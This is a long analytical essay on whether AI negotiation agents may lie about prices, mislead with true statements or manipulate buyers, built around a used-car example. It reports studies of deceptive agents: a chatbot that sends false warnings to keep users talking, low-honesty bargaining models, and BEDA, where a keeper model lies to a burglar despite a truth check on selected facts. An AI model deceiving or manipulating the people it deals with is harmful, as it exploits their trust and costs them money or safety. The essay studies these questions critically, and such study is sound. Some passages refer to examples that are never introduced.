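In the car sale, the agent's true limit, x, is $18,000. Suppose the buyer can pay $21,000 and the two sides settle halfway between that figure and what the buyer believes the agent's limit to be. Each dollar added to the buyer's estimate raises the price by 50 cents, so θ is 0.5. If k is 0.00025, the best exaggeration is $2,000, which costs the dealer $500. The agent therefore says, "I can't go below $20,000."

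| Agent's stated limit | Buyer subtracts | Buyer believes | Sale price | Dealer keeps, after the cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | $19,500 | $19,000 |
| $18,000 | $2,000 | $16,000 | $18,500 | $18,500 |
| $20,000 | nothing | $20,000 | $20,500 | $20,000 |
| $18,000 | nothing | $18,000 | $19,500 | $19,500 |

A buyer who expects the lie pays $19,500, the same as when the agent is honest and the buyer believes it. So far the model supports the trust-based account, but not the further claim that an honest agent puts consumers at a disadvantage. A suspicious buyer who meets an honest agent pays $1,000 less. The agent's honesty hurts that buyer only if the suspicion prevents the sale, as it might for someone who could pay $18,500 and held out for $17,250.

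The result also requires the buyer to expect exactly the right amount of exaggeration. A newcomer who subtracts nothing pays $1,000 too much. Kim, Liang and Hooker find that when exaggeration varies unpredictably, listeners can correct only for the average. If half of all selling agents add $1,000 and half add $3,000, a buyer who subtracts the average of $2,000 will pay $500 too little to the first group and $500 too much to the second.

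A lie does harm even when listeners correctly discount it. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical predator that copies the mating signal of its prey. Once the prey adapt, the signal no longer misleads them, because they take it to mean "mate or predator". The post raises the question of whether the predator is still deceiving anyone. Perhaps it isn't, but real mates have lost a clear way to identify themselves, as had the honest dealer when he insisted on $32,000.

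"No harm" can also mean very little. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models a chatbot whose goal is to keep users talking, and which can tell them that their emotional state is bad. Suppose it is bad 30 per cent of the time, and a user will talk only if at least 60 per cent sure that it is. If the chatbot warns the user whenever the state is bad, and in about two out of seven cases when it is fine, 60 per cent of its warnings are true. The user then talks half the time instead of never. On average the user does no better or worse than with no messages at all, and the whole gain goes to the chatbot. This result assumes that the user knows how often the chatbot lies.

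The airbag claim doesn't fit the model, because it contains no number to adjust. If buyers learned to ignore such claims, dealers who had checked their airbags couldn't convince buyers that they had. Sherwood cites George Akerlof's analysis of this problem in the used-car market. In it, buyers who can't get honest information pay only for average quality, so sellers of good cars withdraw and the average keeps falling.

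### Do buyers distrust a machine as they distrust a dealer?

Kim and colleagues admit they don't know how far people trust a negotiating chatbot about price. People may trust it on every subject, and it gives none of the facial cues that warn a buyer to be careful. They propose asking people how far they believe a stated lowest price, or how surprised they would be to learn that another buyer had paid less, and comparing the answers for human and AI sellers. Their paper reports no results from such a survey. By their rule, lying about a price is wrong if buyers trust the machine, so selling agents would have to pass this test, and the paper doesn't show that any do. In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad studied what people in the United States think of deceptive AI at work, but not how far they would believe a price stated by an AI seller.

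In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only a range. GPT-5.2 rated the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. Honesty averaged 1.0 to 1.3, near the score for statements that are technically true but misleading. Credulity averaged 2.3 to 2.7. Training on profit made agents better at bargaining and less honest.

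The models did not fully discount what they heard, though they usually knew that the other side had reasons to mislead them. Oddly, this didn't cost them money. The uninformed side took between 58 and 70 per cent of the available gain, apparently because it opened with ambitious offers and the informed side moved towards them. This gives some support to the view that talk about limits does little harm, at least between language models bargaining over soap.

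People don't seem to discount sellers' claims fully either. In the laboratory game reported in *Trust Me* (Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter, 2022), senders lied far more when they competed with one another, and receivers failed to see through it. Selling is usually competitive, so this is a problem for the view that listeners adjust to the amount of lying around them. Adjusting to AI sellers should be harder still, because few buyers have dealt with many of them and two agents with different training may exaggerate by very different amounts.

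### Newcomers and candid cultures

Kim and colleagues accept that, on the trust-based account, whether a lie about price is wrong depends on where it is told. They think such a lie is permissible in the United States but not in a Scandinavian country, where negotiators may expect each other to disclose their situation from the start. An agent suited to American buyers would therefore behave wrongly in Sweden. In China, business partners with a long relationship may already know each other's position, while strangers in a street market haggle hard. They call this view pluralism because the same standard, breach of trust, applies everywhere and only the conventions differ.

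Their description of these cultures rests on general impressions. Sherwood cites a study of 1,583 students in eight countries. In a simulated negotiation, at least 80 per cent of the students from each country lied about their company's production capacity. This shows how willing people are to lie, but the account depends only on what their counterparts expected to hear, which the figure doesn't show.

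A company can't tell which convention a visitor to its website grew up with. A Swedish engineer who has just moved to Ohio, or a teenager buying a first car, may take "I can't go below $20,000" literally. Kim and colleagues could answer that convention determines what it is rational to believe, so the engineer has simply made a mistake. That may be fair between two people who can watch each other's reactions, but it is a poor excuse for a company that knows some of its visitors will make this mistake and profits each time they do.

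### Consent, and accepting a risk

Sherwood disputes the common defence that bargainers consent to lies about price. In Sherwood's example, Zach is selling a packaging machine that no customer has asked about. His boss would almost give it away, but Zach tells a customer, Abe, that others are very interested and that his boss forbids discounts. An hour later they agree on 20 per cent off. Sherwood argues that if Abe had consented to lies, Zach could have added "this may or may not be true" to each sentence without changing anything. But that would have made the sentences pointless, because Zach hoped Abe would at least half believe them.

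Strudler answers with the parlour game Liar, Liar, in which players score points by getting others to believe false stories about their own lives. Everyone who joins agrees to be lied to, but the lies still work because nobody knows which statements are false. This is a good reply because it shows that people can consent to lies in general and still be deceived by a particular one.

But Strudler concedes that there is no evidence that people actually consent to lies when they negotiate. Someone who accepts a lift from Marcello, knowing that he sometimes drives drunk, has not consented to his driving drunk. Likewise, someone who walks into a car dealership has not consented to everything that dealers do. So Strudler relies instead on a related idea, assumption of risk. People assume a risk when they knowingly and voluntarily expose themselves to it and it is fair to impose it on them. His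 example is Puritanical Paolo, who announces before joining a poker game that he does not consent to lies. The others laugh, and he plays anyway. Strudler thinks they are allowed to lie to him because he knew the risk and it would be unfair to make them change their game for him.

Sherwood (2025), in *An unreasonable assumption*, rejects this defence as well. The car sale suggests that the defence is hard to apply to machines, because a buyer who thinks the chatbot only reads out the dealer's prices doesn't know the risk. Fairness is also a problem, because the poker players would have to give up their game to suit Paolo, while the dealer would only have to tell the agent not to state a lowest price.

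Whether the buyer acts voluntarily also matters. Sherwood allows that shoppers in a tourist bazaar may give a grudging sort of consent to being lied to, since everyone expects it there and nobody needs the goods. He does not extend this argument to housing, food or basic transport, and many people buy a used car because they can't get to work without one.

### Four other excuses for business lies

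Apart from consent, Sherwood rejects four arguments for treating business lies as special, including self-defence. The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that negotiators may lie about their position when the other side is doing the same and is likely to harm them by it. Sherwood objects that a lie can hardly harm people who see through it, and that people who don't see through it don't know they have anything to defend against. Carson's best answer is that even a failed lie can unsettle people and make them reveal too much, though he grants that this seldom justifies lying back. Self-defence also requires evidence about the particular counterpart, so it could never justify a standing instruction to lie to every buyer.

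Another argument appeals to the general good. In his earlier work, Strudler described price lies as useful signals of how strongly each side feels. Sherwood points out that they can also destroy deals. Suppose Abe would pay up to 90 per cent of the list price and Zach would accept 75. If Zach insists on the full price, Abe claims he can pay only 70, and they believe each other, they will see a gap of 30 points where there is an overlap of 15. Strudler would say that experienced bargainers don't take such claims literally and keep talking. But in his own example, a taxi driver in Madrid who hoped for a higher fare pretended that Strudler's luggage wouldn't fit, and lost the customer because Strudler believed him and rented a car.

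Loyalty is the obvious argument for letting an AI agent lie, since the agent does what its principal wants. On Sherwood's view, an agent acts in the principal's place and has no permission that the principal lacks. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the principal may lie. A dealer's AI agent may lie about the price if the dealer may do so in person, but not otherwise.

A practical worry is that an honest negotiator who is asked "Is that your best price?" must either lie or reveal their limit. Sherwood recommends never discussing best or final offers with anyone, so that a refusal reveals nothing. People find this hard to keep up, but it should be easier with software, since a dealer can have it give every buyer the same reply. Sherwood admits that lying can be profitable in one-off deals, such as used-car sales. Even the honest Zach in his rewritten example tells Abe that the firm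 is "expecting a lot of interest" when nobody has enquired, which shows how easily a bargainer who avoids lies can still mislead with true statements.

### When neither side can trust the other

Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, proposed an account between these positions. They asked why people who consider themselves decent condone lies about settlement terms but condemn most other lies. Their answer, the Mutual Trust Principle, is that it is unfair to make people take a significant risk or make a significant sacrifice for others when they have no reason to trust those others to do the same.

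Strudler attacked this principle with the case of two software entrepreneurs, Smith and Jones. Smith would do anything to get ahead, perhaps even use violence, so Strudler said the principle would let Jones beat him up to get his trade secrets. In *Deception and Mutual Trust* (1995), Dees and Cramton replied that law and custom have "tamed" violence and fraud, so Jones can call the police. Nothing comparable protects a bargainer who is honest about a reservation price. They also revised the principle so that an obligation weakens only if people in that setting lack good reason to trust one another and being the only one to hold back would bring significant losses that would not exist where trust was possible. Missing out on Smith's secrets is not such a loss.

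Strudler disagrees with Dees and Cramton about whether lies about price are morally regrettable. Dees and Cramton call a practice morally regrettable if the world would be better with less of it, even when no individual is to blame for joining in. Strudler saw these lies as a tool that helps people who, for innocent reasons, can't trust each other. Dees and Cramton answer that a false statement that both parties can decode is a signal and deceives nobody, while a real attempt to mislead has no proven benefits and wastes time and goodwill.

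The signal-jamming example fits Dees and Cramton's view closely. The dealer keeps $19,000 when everyone lies and everyone expects it, but would keep $19,500 if buyers could believe an honest agent. The buyer pays the same either way, so the lying achieves nothing and costs the dealer $500. But if an agent becomes honest before buyers learn to believe it, the dealer keeps only $18,500. Strudler's best reply is that negotiators have to work in the world as it is, where honest people often lose. That excuses the individual negotiator but gives no reason to be content with the practice, so Dees and Cramton have the better argument on this point.

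*Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* (1993) sets aside the question of when lies are justified and looks for ways to build trust. A later reply by the same authors mentions no-haggle pricing and services that tell buyers what the dealer paid for a car. A company that decides what its agent says to thousands of buyers is in a better position to try such measures than a lone salesperson, so it is less justified in claiming that honesty is too expensive.

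### Poker and Diplomacy

Games are the easiest case. Poker players know the rules, join by choice and can leave, and the result mostly affects the people at the table. Sherwood, who rejects lying in business, accepts that this is generally true of poker but says business has no such "closed circle". If Abe pays too much for a packaging machine, patients may pay more for their medicine.

Another weakness in Carr's comparison is that poker players usually bluff by betting, without asserting anything. The equivalent in the car sale is "$20,500, take it or leave it", which the agent can say without stating anything false about its limit.

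The board game Diplomacy is closer to negotiation because players make their alliances by talking, and the rules let them break their promises. Players have good reason to expect betrayal, and one who complained about it would sound like Paolo. An AI agent may therefore deceive its opponents about its plans, although it is less clear that people who expect lies from one another have also agreed to play against an undisclosed machine such as Cicero. The permission also covers only play within the game, so a poker agent that may bluff about its cards still may not lie about the entry fee.

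### The price and the airbags

For the two lies in the car sale, the accounts give these answers:

| Account | "I can't go below $20,000." | "Our mechanics certified the airbags last month." |
|---|---|---|
| Carr | Permissible as a move in the game | Wrong only if the law forbids it, which fraud law generally does |
| Kim and colleagues | Permissible if convention tells buyers to disbelieve it, even from a machine | Wrong, because it invites trust |
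| Strudler | Permissible if the buyer knowingly runs a fair risk | Outside his defence, which covers only reservation prices |
| Dees and Cramton | Regrettable, but excusable if trust is lacking and honesty would be costly | Inexcusable, because law and custom already protect buyers from fraud |
| Sherwood | Wrong | Wrong |

Nobody here offers a good defence of the lie about the airbags. Even if the buyer had somehow consented to being lied to, they could not have consented for the passengers.

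Lying about the lowest price is harder to judge, but its more careful defenders all attach conditions. The buyer must expect the lie or knowingly accept the risk of it, or the dealer must have no way to be honest without losing too much. The agent on a dealer's website can't confirm what visitors expect, and it can decline to discuss the lowest price without losing much. So on present evidence, it should not tell this lie to a member of the public. It would have a better excuse for telling it to a professional buyer's bargaining agent, set up by people who know how such systems behave. The airbag claim would be just as wrong there, because a person would still have to drive the car.

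## Is a true but misleading statement better than a lie?

A dealer who accepts that the agent must not lie about the airbags may still want it to say "This car has had one owner" and leave out the crash. Software can search systematically for such statements. BEDA, which Li and colleagues released in December 2025, decides what to say by estimating what the other party knows. In competitive conversations, it selects only facts that the speaker believes are true.

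### How BEDA chooses a fact

BEDA works from a fixed list of possible facts about the situation, called events. A small language model, trained on earlier dialogues, estimates from the conversation which events are true and which the counterpart already knows. BEDA uses these estimates to select events, and a large language model then writes the message.

In a competitive conversation, BEDA looks for what Li and colleagues call an adversarial dialogue act. If A is the speaker, B the listener and E an event, telling B that E is such an act when

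P_A(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_A(¬K_B E) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here P_A is the probability A assigns, K_B E means B knows E, ¬ means "not", and ε is a small margin of doubt. In words, A is confident that E is true and that B doesn't know it. For cooperative conversations, BEDA uses an alignment dialogue act, in which A is confident that E is true and that B already knows it.

Suppose ε is 0.1, so that being confident means being at least 90 per cent sure. With invented probabilities, the dealer's agent might sort five events like this:

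| Event | Probability that it is true | Probability that the buyer does not know it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car has had one owner | 0.99 | 0.95 | Adversarial |
| The owner crashed it | 0.98 | 0.97 | Adversarial |
| The car is red | 1.00 | 0.02 | Alignment |
| The tyres will last another year | 0.70 | 0.95 | Neither, because the agent is unsure |
| Mechanics certified the airbags last month | 0.01 | 1.00 | Neither, because it is almost certainly false |

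The rule excludes the airbag claim but allows both the crash and the single owner. BEDA treats all events that pass as equally good, so the language model chooses how to use them based on its task. A model tasked with getting the best price would presumably mention the single owner and leave out the crash.

### The keeper and the burglar

Li and colleagues tested the adversarial rule by having language models play both sides of a game adapted from work by Thilo Hagendorff. A burglar chooses between two containers, one of which holds something valuable, and the keeper tries to talk the burglar into opening the other one. The circumstances vary. For instance, a noise may come from one container, or someone may have warned the burglar that the keeper lies.

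In one game, a resin container held an antique Rolex and a Tupperware box held a pen cap. The keeper mentioned noises to make the resin container seem suspicious, and called the Tupperware untouched and safer. The burglar replied that his friend David had opened the Tupperware three hours earlier. BEDA's estimator correctly added this to the facts the burglar knew, and the keeper adjusted its story. It said that the watch might still be in the Tupperware, since David had opened it only three hours ago, and that the noises made the resin container more suspicious. The burglar chose the Tupperware and got the pen cap.

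The table shows how often the keeper succeeded in misleading the burglar, averaged over three runs.

| Language model | No belief estimates | Random estimates | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.4% | 80.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.7% | 59.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 56.4% | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 46.6% | 43.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 36.3% | 41.3% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 47.6% | 52.3% | 64.8% |
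| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 80.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% |

BEDA helped every model, with gains from 5.0 points for the larger Llama 2 to 20.6 for GPT-4.1-nano. The average gain was about 11 points, compared with about two when the estimates were random, so most of it came from good estimates of what the burglar didn't know.

A burglar who ignored the keeper and guessed between the two containers would be wrong about half the time, though this baseline is rough because some burglars had already looked inside one. By that standard, GPT-4.1-nano had almost no influence without BEDA and a good deal with it. Burglars facing Llama 3.1 were wrong less often than if they had guessed, even when it used BEDA. Li and colleagues did not test BEDA on people, who might be harder or easier to fool.

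### True facts in untrue sentences

BEDA requires the selected event to be true, but not the sentence that the language model builds on it. In the watch game, the keeper knew that the Tupperware held a pen cap, but it told the burglar that the watch might be there and used a true fact about David to make this plausible. Li and colleagues describe the reply as deliberately vague, but it seems to be a lie.

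In another game, a miniature painting was in a plastic pouch. BEDA gave the keeper this fact as true and unknown to the burglar. The keeper then insisted twice that the painting was in the other container, adding "Trust me on this one". The lie failed because the burglar had seen the painting in the pouch four hours earlier, which the estimator had missed. Li and colleagues present the game as a failure because the keeper used its information poorly, not because it lied.

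Nothing in the setup prevented this. The prompt gave the model the context, both players' beliefs and the task, but didn't tell it to be truthful. The safeguards that Li and colleagues list, such as safety-screened models, target harmful content. Even the truth test on events had no effect in this game, because the keeper's own list of facts counted as true from the start. A dealer who wanted to show that an agent was honest would therefore need someone to check its finished sentences, since showing that it selects only true facts wouldn't be enough.

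### A definition that also fits a doctor

BEDA's definition is also too broad to pick out misleading speech. A doctor who gives a patient a diagnosis is confident that it is true and that the patient doesn't know it, so the diagnosis counts as an adversarial dialogue act. So does telling the buyer about the crash. If a regulator banned adversarial acts in this sense, the dealer's agent could tell the buyer only things the buyer already knew, such as the color of the car.

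The same thing happened in one of BEDA's experiments, in which two campers negotiated over food, water and firewood. The "adversarial" act was to reveal a preference that the other camper didn't know about. This is ordinary disclosure, and it can help both sides find a good trade.

Li and colleagues write that speakers often use such acts for misdirection, but their formal definition doesn't mention any intention to mislead. By contrast, the dictionary definition of lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes and criticises, requires both a false statement and an "intention to deceive".

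Defining a misleading truth would require adding a false belief, F, such as that the car has never crashed. The speaker would have to know that F is false and expect E to make the listener more confident of F. If the buyer starts out 60 per cent sure that the car has never crashed, hearing about the single owner might raise this to 80 per cent, while hearing about the crash would lower it to zero. The added condition therefore distinguishes two statements that BEDA's definition treats alike.

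A statement's effect on the buyer isn't quite enough to show that the seller meant to mislead. A seller who truthfully answers "How many owners has it had?" may raise the buyer's confidence just as much without trying to mislead anyone. The difference lies in why the speaker chose the statement. A planner that scores several candidate messages may at least leave a record of the ones it rejected.

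### Whose inference is it?

A common defence of misleading truths is that listeners draw the false conclusion themselves. Berstler's *What's the Good of Language?* quotes a 1997 version by the philosopher Jonathan Adler. Explaining an idea he found in Kant, Adler wrote that a rational person is "fully responsible for the inference he draws". A standard example comes from Genesis. King Abimelech asks Abraham whether Sarah is his wife, and Abraham, who fears for his life, answers that she is his sister. She is both, but the king concludes that she isn't his wife. On this view, Abraham is responsible for what he said but not for the king's conclusion. The dealer could likewise say that the agent reported the number of owners and the buyer inferred the rest.

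The philosopher Jennifer Saul rejects this defence. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* compares two mugging victims. One keeps to safe streets, while the other wanders through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet in plain view. The reckless victim helped to bring the crime about, but the mugger is no less guilty. In the same way, the buyer's part in forming a false belief doesn't reduce the dealer's guilt. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), Saul concludes that people who feel a need to deceive might as well lie, except in a few special contexts.

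The reviewer is uneasy about the comparison, because a mugging victim needn't do anything, while a misled listener has to form the false belief. But the listener has less choice about this than the objection suggests. As Webber (2013) points out in *Liar!*, people in a conversation are obliged to assume that the other person is cooperating, and what a speaker implies follows from that assumption. A buyer who asks about the car's history and is told about its one owner has to assume that this is the important thing to know. The agent picked the line because buyers reason this way, so the dealer can hardly blame them for it. If Abraham's answer is excusable, it is because he was afraid of execution, and that fear would largely excuse a lie too.

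Making listeners responsible for their inferences also creates a practical problem. Leth (2022) argues in *Lying and Misleading in Context* that if speakers answer only for what they explicitly say, holding them responsible at all becomes practically impossible. A company could adopt Adler's principle as a drafting rule and replace every profitable lie with a hint that has the same effect.

*Better lie* goes further, arguing that misleading is generally worse than lying because it exploits a greater trust. Both the liar and the misleader need the listener to accept a sentence, but the misleader also needs the listener to work out, in good faith, what the speaker meant by it. This fairly describes how the one-owner line works, though it seems odd to conclude that an agent that denied the crash outright would have treated the buyer better.

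### Why lying might still be worse

Berstler also rejects the argument from inference, but gives another reason to think lying is worse. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Berstler holds that words keep their meanings because speakers are generally truthful and listeners generally trust them. A liar takes advantage of this practice without doing a fair share to maintain it, while a misleader deceives the listener but still uses words truthfully. So, all else equal, there is always one more reason not to lie than not to mislead.

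That extra reason doesn't make misleading someone acceptable. In one of Berstler's examples, a professor who hates a student finds a devastating error in the student's paper. The professor tells him only that the paper raises important questions, hoping he will submit it to a conference and embarrass himself. Lying about the paper would perhaps have been slightly worse, but the student would have been just as humiliated.

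Webber argues that a liar who gets caught loses credibility altogether, because people can no longer rely on what the liar states or implies. A misleader who gets caught loses credibility only in what they imply, so people can still get the truth by asking a direct question. Webber's example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the former British Home Secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times in two minutes. Howard never answered it, and his evasions made it obvious that he was hiding something, but Webber thinks his refusal to lie arguably made his direct statements more credible.

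The argument also covers talk with no regard for truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Webber places it between misleading truths and lies, because a listener can still assume that the speaker won't say anything they believe is false. The silicone watch case that El and Zou's model invented may be an example. BEDA's confidence requirement is useful here because it rejects doubtful events, such as the guess about the tyres, as well as false ones.

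Webber's argument is the more useful of the two for the car sale because the buyer can act on it. A buyer who is told that the car has had one owner can ask whether it has ever been in an accident. An agent that never lies must then admit the crash, refuse to answer or change the subject.

### What misleading truths do to people

Changing the subject works better than Webber's example suggests. Rogers and colleagues had 80 students play the owner of land worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer, a research assistant with a script, secretly planned a commercial development. The experimenters prompted the students to ask the buyer directly about the plans. Some buyers told the truth, some said they would build housing, and others answered, truthfully, "We have only ever developed residential property before." The students then wrote down the lowest price they would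 accept, and later found out what the buyer had planned.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Average lowest price | Buyer's honesty, as rated afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Misleading truth | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The misleading truth had about 85 per cent of the lie's effect on the price, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Once the students knew the facts, their willingness to negotiate with the buyer again fell by 2.1 points on a seven-point scale after either kind of deception. Nearly all the students who were told the misleading truth drew the wrong conclusion, even though they had asked the right question and the reply didn't answer it. Even Paxman, who already suspected the answer, had to ask his question twelve times.

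Another 155 people read about a similar negotiation online and rated how unethical the answers were. The misleading answer scored 4.3 out of 7 and the lie 4.6, a difference too small to mean much. The honest answer scored 3.2.

People who mislead with a true statement tend to see it as more ethical than lying. In an online experiment, Rogers and colleagues asked 550 participants to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start, to a buyer who asks whether it has ever had problems. Half of the participants could tell the truth or lie that the car had never had any. The other half could tell the truth or give a true but misleading reply, that the car had started without trouble the week before at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. A sale earned a one-dollar bonus, and the chance of a sale was 30 per cent with the truth, 60 per cent with the misleading reply and 80 per cent with the lie. Even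 so, only 55 per cent of those who could lie did so, while 71 per cent of those who could mislead did. The misleading reply also received a higher average rating for ethics, 4.1 out of 7 against 2.1 for the lie.

Sellers who would hesitate to lie will therefore mislead buyers with less guilt, and buyers who find out will be about as angry as if the seller had lied. Rogers and colleagues also found that people judge a true but misleading statement more harshly when it answers a direct question than when the speaker volunteers it.

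Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, has faced allegations, which she denies, of fabricating data in other work. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about the origin of this paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data only for a survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. None of the figures given here comes from that survey.

A separate experiment had a similar result. In *Is lying morally different from misleading?*, Wiegmann reports how 761 participants judged ten pairs of cases. In one pair, Dennis plans to go to a party and wants to keep an annoying friend away. He can lie by telling her that he isn't going, or mislead her by saying, truthfully, that he has to work. Participants generally judged lying and misleading to be morally equal, but most said they would rather mislead than lie if they had to deceive someone.

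This is awkward for Berstler, who tries to explain a general feeling that lying is worse. It is also a problem for Webber, because the participants thought that lying and misleading would do about the same damage to future trust. People may have good reason to keep trusting the direct statements of someone who has misled them, as Webber argues, but a company should not count on its customers doing so.

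### One owner, and a rule of literal truth

For the buyer, the one-owner line is nearly as bad as a false statement that the car has never crashed, because they end up with the same car either way. Berstler's extra reason against lying may well be real, but it doesn't change that outcome. The agent has no good defence for using the line to answer a question about accidents. The line is a little better as an opening remark, because sellers may reasonably start with a car's good points and the buyer can still ask about the rest. But even then, the agent chose it to hide the crash, which may affect the car's safety as well as its price.

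Suppose a regulator required only that everything the agent says be literally true. This would stop the claim about the airbags, the invented buyer at four o'clock and the false $20,000 limit, provided the rule applied to the finished sentence and not, as in BEDA, to the fact behind it. It would also be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector could compare the agent's messages with the dealer's records without having to work out what each buyer came to believe.

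However, it can be unclear whether a statement is literally true. Saul discusses a nurse who wants a patient to die. A colleague holds up a bottle of heart medicine and asks whether the patient has had enough, and the nurse answers, "Dave's had enough." The nurse doesn't say enough of what. Under the definition that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews attributes to Saul, such a statement is a lie if the speaker believes every acceptable way of completing it is false. If a buyer asks about the airbags and the agent replies, "It's all been checked", a dealer who had checked the oil and the tyres might claim that the sentence could be completed truthfully. The regulator would have to decide which completions a reasonable buyer would accept.

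A larger problem is that the rule leaves most of the incentive to deceive. In the land experiment, a misleading truth achieved most of what a lie did. Training under a ban on false sentences might therefore produce more remarks like the one about the owner. Nobody has shown this for dialogue agents, but in the used-car experiment, people misled buyers more often when they could do it with a true sentence.

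A rule against false statements would most help buyers who know what to ask. For dealing with misleaders, Webber recommends a catch-all question suggested by Adler: "To the best of your knowledge, are there other relevant facts?" An agent that could not say anything false would have to mention the car's crash or visibly avoid the question. A buyer who didn't know to ask would probably be pleased to hear that the car had had only one owner, and move on to the price without learning about the crash.

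## When does influence on a human become unacceptable manipulation?

Insults, guilt trips, nagging and charm can influence a buyer without any false statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten such tactics, including making people doubt their own judgment and threatening to sulk. All ten could reasonably be called manipulation, but philosophers don't agree on what they have in common. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry and revised it in March 2026, defends one of the competing accounts.

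### Four accounts and where each one fails

People often describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but ordinary manipulation rarely does. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as popularly imagined, because people would buy a drink in response to a message they hadn't noticed. A buyer who signs out of guilt, however, has noticed the guilt and given it weight. Expanding the description to cover all non-rational influence would include too much. People who dress up for an interview give the employer little evidence about what they are like from day to day, and hardly anyone would call that manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people often believe a credible source without consciously weighing what it says, which doesn't mean that the source has manipulated them.

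Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this account as especially influential. The definition fits the one-owner line well, since the buyer doesn't know why the agent brought up the number of owners. Klenk offers the counterexample of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. Buyers may know what the smell is for and still be swayed by it.

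Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that someone who sees the pressure and gives in has made a choice, even if a poor one. But Klenk points out that if an influence stops being manipulative once the target notices it, the obvious remedy is to teach buyers to be more alert, even though the seller is the one who should change.

Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention faulty. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters little to the choice. Lying is a special case. The account also covers the one-owner line, which draws attention away from the crash, and guilt trips, which produce more guilt than the situation deserves.

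Supporters of this approach disagree about whether the speaker's own view determines what is faulty. Suppose the dealer's booking system wrongly shows another viewing at four, and the agent tells the buyer. If the test is what the speaker regards as faulty, as Noggle proposed, the agent has made an innocent mistake. If the test is whether the belief really is faulty, the agent has manipulated the buyer, which seems too harsh. Neither test easily explains the teenager who nags for a new phone until a parent gives in, because the parent may have no false beliefs or unsuitable feelings, only a strong wish for quiet.

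Nagging is easier to explain as pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug would upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best choice but takes it to stay on good terms. The doctor has gone beyond persuasion but hasn't coerced the patient. However, a seller can manipulate a buyer without applying pressure, by keeping them talking about the sound system so that they forget to ask about the brakes. Pressure isn't always manipulative, either. A buyer who says they will go to another dealer unless the price comes down is pressuring the seller, and nobody objects to that.

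Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers most examples but doesn't explain why people use one word for both. Noggle (2025) argues that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery gives people faulty mental states, while manipulative pressure gets them to act against their own better judgment. That fits a buyer who thinks a car is overpriced but signs to end an awkward conversation. It fits less well if the buyer has a crying baby and pays $200 too much to end an hour of haggling, because that may be a sensible trade. Noggle writes that it remains to be seen whether this part of the theory will convince people.

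Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. A regulator who took this advice could ban invented deadlines and insults without first deciding what they have in common.

### Subliminal influence and influence in plain sight

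A central worry in Smolinski and colleagues' 2026 ethical guidelines for AI negotiation agents is that agents could exploit people through subliminal or unconscious influence. The Replication Index blog post *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* argues that the evidence they cite is weak.

The guidelines rely on well-known experiments from 1996, in which people who had seen words associated with old age later walked more slowly. In 2012, Doyen and colleagues repeated the test with a larger sample and automated measurement, and their first experiment did not reproduce the effect. An older meta-analysis of subliminal advertising found a correlation of only 0.059 between the advertising and consumers' choices, which would account for about a third of one per cent of the variation in those choices.

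As Replication Index points out, an agent does not need such techniques, because ordinary persuasion works on people who are fully aware of it. The more realistic danger is that an agent can flatter, create urgency, build trust or find the argument that appeals to a particular person. "Therapist 2.0" worked this way in the MIT competition, though its counterparts were other AI agents.

The criticism is convincing about priming, but influence can be hidden without being subliminal. The agent could praise the car's crash rating to a buyer who has mentioned a baby, and its acceleration to one who has mentioned a divorce. Both buyers can read every word, but neither knows what the agent would have stressed to somebody else. A rule against subliminal techniques would not cover this, and it would forbid something that barely works. The critic accepts that the ethical concern behind the guidelines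 is legitimate, so the guidelines mainly need a better argument for their conclusion on this point.

### Can a program manipulate without intending to?

On Noggle's 1996 account, manipulation requires an attempt to lead someone astray, and it isn't clear that a program attempts anything in that sense. Even people can manipulate others without trying to lead anyone astray. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts are a manipulative way of making them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

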